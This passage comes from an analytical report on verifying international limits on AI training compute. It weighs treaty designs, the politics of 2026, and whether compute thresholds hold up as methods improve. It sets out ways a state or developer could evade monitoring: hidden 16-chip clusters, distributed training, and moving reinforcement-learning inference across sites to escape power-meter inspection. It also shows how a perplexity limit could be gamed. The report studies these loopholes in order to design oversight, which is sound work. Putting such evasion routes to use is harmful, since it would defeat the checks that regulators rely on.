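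Trager and colleagues exclude military AI from their scheme because they expect arms control to be slower and harder. This makes the scheme easier for states to accept, but a government could evade it by moving a training run to a military data centre. Scher and colleagues would include military sites but let the most sensitive ones rely more on automated monitoring and less on visits by foreigners. This concession may be unavoidable, but automated monitoring is currently the least proven part of verification, so the sites that most worry other countries would have the weakest checks.

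The United States would give up the most under a cap, because it is ahead. Scher and colleagues list the loss of its technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. A more limited deal might appeal to American business. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies could sell more chips if officials could verify how foreign buyers used them, because narrower rules could then replace some bans on whole countries. China might welcome a cap that stopped a stronger rival, unless it expected to overtake that rival. Four years of American export controls would give it good reason to distrust any scheme that withheld chips as a punishment.

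Countries with little compute worry instead that others will make the rules without them. Under MIRI's design, they would lose access to chips if they didn't join, and even as members they would take part in the Council's discussions only by invitation. The organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues would offer them more, by including them on its board, sharing safe AI technology with them and monitoring companies for governments that could not afford their own regulator. The IAEA's board, which guarantees seats to the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, shows that leading states can have a larger say without being the only members.

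### Who would control the inspectors?

An inspectorate strong enough to stop a determined government could also abuse its power. Under the MIRI draft, anyone in a member country who wanted to use 16 H100s for much more than a week of training would need permission from American and Chinese officials, unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work. The Council might also be able to switch chips off remotely. The American and Chinese vetoes would stop either country from using the system against the other, but would not protect a third country from the two acting together.

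The restrictions on research would also give governments new powers at home. Officials would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. A government could misuse these powers to watch people for other reasons.

Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their plan could serve authoritarian ends, but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence and managed to control it, between one and ten people might end up with more power than anyone has ever had. This is a strong answer for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it is coming would be agreeing to a lasting surveillance system to prevent something that might never happen.

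Better design could reduce the danger. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to operations that use thousands of chips for several months, which would exempt universities and small companies. They are especially wary of devices that can both monitor and disable a chip, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any decision to disable one. MIRI's 16-chip limit is hard to reconcile with such a narrow scope.

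### Where politics stood at the end of 2026

During 2026, the idea of slowing AI down spread from non-profits to the heads of the largest developers. Most of their proposals deal with companies and models, and few cover data centres in any detail.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to create tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Workload verification would be an obvious candidate for such a tool, but the signatories did not propose a limit on chips.

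Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Officials might enforce a block on training by ordering a data-centre operator to stop the job, but the other measures apply to developers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

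On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is a property of the model, not the chips. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

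The White House has relied on voluntary promises. Six companies, including Nvidia and several of the largest owners of AI chips, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These steps carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump in September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The steps concern how companies manage themselves and do not limit compute or open data centres to foreign inspectors.

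When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the agreement, which cover risks, benefits and incidents but mention neither chips nor data centres. The two governments also use different names for the subject. The White House said that the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text calls it AI.

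Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

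Even MIRI's plan allows for a slow start, with measures to build confidence and transparency before any cap. An incident channel would be one such measure. Exchanging lists of large data centres would go further, and each government could use satellites to partly check the lists it received, without sending inspectors.

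## Will compute remain a useful lever as AI methods change?

Any limit on training compute, whether in a national law or a treaty, relies on a close link between a model's abilities and the compute used to train it. Better training methods weaken that link, as do several other changes in how developers build and run AI.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and said Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ since June. The company expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most developers because it believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. Asking for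 stricter rules on itself makes the disclosure more credible, although claiming superior efficiency also promotes the company.

### How fast does the need for compute fall?

Suppose that a model with certain abilities takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and that better methods reduce the requirement threefold every year. After t years,

compute needed = 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ.

That gives about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years and 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would cover the first developer to build such a model but not one that matched it two years later.

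Limits on chips also become less effective as methods improve. A Chinese company can rent just under 760 H100s from a foreign data centre without triggering the American licence requirement. At the speed assumed for the hypothetical Johor cluster, 760 chips would need nearly 14 years for the original run. They would need about 18 months with methods from two years after the original run, and about two months with methods from four years after it.

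The threefold rate is only an assumption. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured the change by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and comparing them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two effects multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

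Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, and small experiments may understate progress at the frontier. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more as training runs grow. In an example with invented numbers, one design saves almost no compute at 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If this pattern is common, compute controls would remain partly effective, because someone with a small hidden cluster would gain less from a leaked method than a frontier developer would.

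How long a control lasts depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 3.6 years | 7.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |

Progress may have become much faster in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

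A developer can lower its loss with better methods or a bigger training run, and the published figures do not separate the two, so they do not show that the need for compute is falling seven times as fast. The fast improvement also followed almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, in which OpenAI's pretraining barely improved (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and a stock of unused compute all at once. If so, the fast improvement is partly OpenAI catching up, and it should slow down.

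Two broader indices of model capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR, the evaluation organisation that published the analysis by Cotra and colleagues, suggests as a hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use additional output. The loss figures are a good reason to review thresholds more often, but they are a poor basis for choosing a new annual rate.

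*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that rely on verifying compute, since small unmonitored clusters might become dangerous sooner than the treaties' designers assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, which leaves room for Anthropic's strongest ones to have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods discovered since then save a factor of three, so matching it would still take 10²⁶. These are an outsider's estimates, but the distinction matters because a compute threshold can cover a company's most capable model even if it misses most of the others.

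### Reinforcement learning and inference

Pretraining is no longer the only stage that uses a lot of compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour whatever led to good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

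The spread of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, coincided with faster progress on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers increased reinforcement learning and inference compute in the same few months, so Epoch AI cannot say how much each contributed.

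A training threshold can cover reinforcement learning. California's law counts both the original run and later training, and Anthropic's figures also include later training. Leaving out reinforcement learning would make a large difference. According to a forum comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, by 2025 reinforcement learning for Grok 4 used almost as much compute as pretraining.

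Detecting reinforcement learning from outside a data centre may be harder than counting the compute it uses. Much of the work is generating attempts, which is inference, so the chips do not all have to calculate and exchange results in step. Inspectors who use power meters to look for the regular rhythm of pretraining could miss this part. An operator could also generate the attempts at several ordinary inference sites and send only the useful ones to a smaller training cluster. Inspectors would then have to find out where each site's output was going.

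Training thresholds do not count the compute used to run a finished model. A developer could keep a training run just under a limit and make up some of the difference by letting the model work longer on each question. Every question would then require extra compute, so the developer would need more chips for as long as it offered the service. This weakens rules about training runs but makes authority over data centres more valuable.

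### Copying abilities from larger models

Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, one. It lets a developer acquire abilities without repeating most of the computation that produced them. In early 2025 a team led from Stanford University took an open model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on 1,000 problems with worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model, s1, beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 at competition mathematics. Even if every chip had run at full speed, the job would have taken only

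16 × 10¹⁵ × 1,560 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or about 400,000 times less than the EU threshold.

The Stanford figure leaves out the training of the open model and the Google model, and the method needed both. Controls on large training runs can therefore still delay when an ability first appears. Once a model with that ability is on sale, a regulator who counts chips can do little to stop others from copying it. The developer can try to stop them by watching for suspicious accounts and limiting how much each customer can query the model.

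Publishing the weights makes even those precautions irrelevant. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold it, fewer than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. California's legislature foresaw part of this problem. Its 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

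### Training across distant sites

Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, using its own fast network. An overseer who knows the operator can count such sites together, as the American rule on linked data centres does. Training over the ordinary internet, on machines with many different owners, would be much harder to track.

Two public runs show how far that approach had come by early 2026. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of text in 2024, using machines on three continents. Covenant-72B followed in 2026 with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. A common approximation puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

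INTELLECT-1: 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations

Covenant-72B: 6 × 7.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Training Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much compute as training Covenant-72B. However, the loss of efficiency from distributed training was modest. INTELLECT-1's chips spent between 4 and 17 per cent of their time waiting for the network, depending on how far apart they were, and Covenant-72B's spent about 6 per cent. Losses of that size would hardly deter a government that wanted to evade a treaty. It would find it harder to gather enough chips and keep them all working.

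An evader would need about 1,050 H100s to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in a year, at the speed assumed for the Johor cluster. That is 66 clusters of 16, plus a few more to make up for the slow connections between them. Each cluster would probably have to hold a full copy of the model, which limits the model's size. But if someone can secretly buy dozens of small clusters, exempting them is much less safe, so distributed training makes it more important to track chips from the factory.

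### The growth of the largest sites

Frontier developers also benefit from better methods, and they keep adding chips. Epoch AI found that the record computing capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase each year. If efficiency also triples each year, the owner of the largest site could do about ten times as much useful training as the year before, while someone with a fixed stock of hidden chips could do three times as much.

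The hidden project would therefore fall further behind the frontier even as its own models improved. A wide lead over it is valuable in a military competition, or where defenders can use the best models to find and repair weaknesses first. The lead offers less protection against dangers such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, because a model that was at the frontier three years earlier could still do as much harm as when it was new.

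The record for electrical power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months. The ratio of the two growth rates suggests that each year the largest sites get about 1.4 times as much computing from the same amount of electricity as they did the year before. A site too small to detect by satellite could therefore become more capable without becoming more visible, if its owner could obtain new chips.

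Anthropic's figures also suggest that the largest sites do not necessarily produce the largest training runs. Developers use much of their compute for experiments and for serving customers. The case for compute governance requires only that training the most capable models still takes more compute than all but a few organisations can gather, which so far appears to be true.

### Can governments keep lowering the threshold?

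California has planned for revision by requiring its technology department to review who counts as a frontier developer. The criteria in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. A compute threshold meets all three criteria fairly well.

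Lowering a threshold brings in sites that are more numerous and harder to detect. A run of 10²⁵ operations occupies about 10,000 H100s for a month, and a run of 10²⁴ needs a tenth of that. Sites for the smaller run are well below the size that satellites can reliably detect, and many more companies and universities could own one. If the need for compute fell threefold a year, a threshold that followed it down from 10²⁶ would reach 10²⁴ in about four years. Regulators would then be collecting reports on many harmless projects.

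They could instead remove the threshold for some duties. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. Such rules would cover efficient developers as well as large ones, but the state would need some way other than compute use to identify the smaller ones.

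### Perplexity as a rival yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to measure the models themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, learning to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts data, should therefore track progress in that underlying intelligence. It would be one of the measures behind the shared limits that OpenAI has proposed.

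Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. For each token in a test text, the evaluator records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always guessing among four equally likely options. Perplexity falls when pretraining improves, even if the developer uses no more compute. A fixed compute threshold misses that improvement because it counts only operations.

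Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he objects to basing a limit on it, partly because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. As Lorica summarises the argument, a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. They could also spend the waiting period discovering better training methods and use them all as soon as the limit rose.

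Developers could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to text containing that letter. An auditor would notice that trick, but might need to read the training code and data to catch a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, arguing that companies could tighten an imperfect standard later. They would prefer a standard that also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

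A compute total can include reinforcement learning but does not reflect gains in efficiency, whereas perplexity reflects efficiency gains in pretraining but not reinforcement learning. An overseer does not need to see the model to calculate the most computation a group of chips could have done. To measure perplexity, the overseer needs a test text that the developer has not trained on, and must either have access to the model or rely on the developer's reported result. Compute is therefore better suited to deciding which developers an auditor should visit, and tests of the finished model are better suited to deciding what those developers may do next.

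### Which uses of compute controls will last?

Compute will probably remain useful to governments longest as a way to limit very large deployments of AI. If each copy of a model performs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token and produces 50 tokens a second, a million copies would need 10¹⁹ operations a second. That would take about 100,000 H100s running at a tenth of their peak 16-bit speed, which is more than the estimated capacity of Oracle's site on Batam. Better methods will reduce the number, but anyone who wants to run millions of AI workers, or offer a model to a whole country, will probably still need large data centres for many years.

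Compute should remain a practical way to identify frontier developers as long as their best models need tens of thousands of chips. It could easily stay practical for the rest of the decade if governments revise thresholds every year or so and count the compute used in all stages of training. A sudden improvement in efficiency, perhaps from AI systems doing AI research, could make it impractical sooner.

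Compute controls work for a much shorter time when the aim is to keep an existing ability from a determined rival. If efficiency triples each year, a rival with a tenth of the compute that the ability first required can reproduce it in about two years, and a rival with a hundredth can do so in about four. The delay will be shorter if the rival can distil a model already on sale or buy chips from a supplier outside the controls, such as Huawei. Publishing the weights of a model with the ability ends the delay at once.
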